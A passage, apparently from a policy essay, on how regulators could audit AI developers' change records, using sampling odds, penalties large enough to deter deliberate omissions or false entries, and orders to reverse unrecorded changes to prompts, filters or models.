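Inspectors wouldn't have to read all 200 entries. If 20 of the 200 changes had no record and an inspector chose 12 changes at random, the chance of choosing at least one of the 20 would be about 73 per cent. False entries are harder to find, because the inspector has to compare them with logs and messages and interview staff.

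Penalties should depend on what went wrong. If a company forgets to record a minor change, it should repair the record and run another drill, as Bouzoukas suggests. Deliberately leaving out a record needs a stronger response. Suppose an honest record would add $2 million to the damages a company expects to pay, and inspectors catch one missing record in four. The company can then expect to save money by omitting the record unless the penalty is above $8 million. New York's current maximum of $3 million for a repeated violation would be far too low in this case. A knowingly false entry should carry a larger penalty than a missing one, or companies would have an incentive to invent reassuring reasons.

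A regulator could also treat a change without a record as unreviewed and order the developer to reassess or reverse it. This would work for a prompt, a filter or a model that the developer runs on its own computers, but not for weights it has already published.
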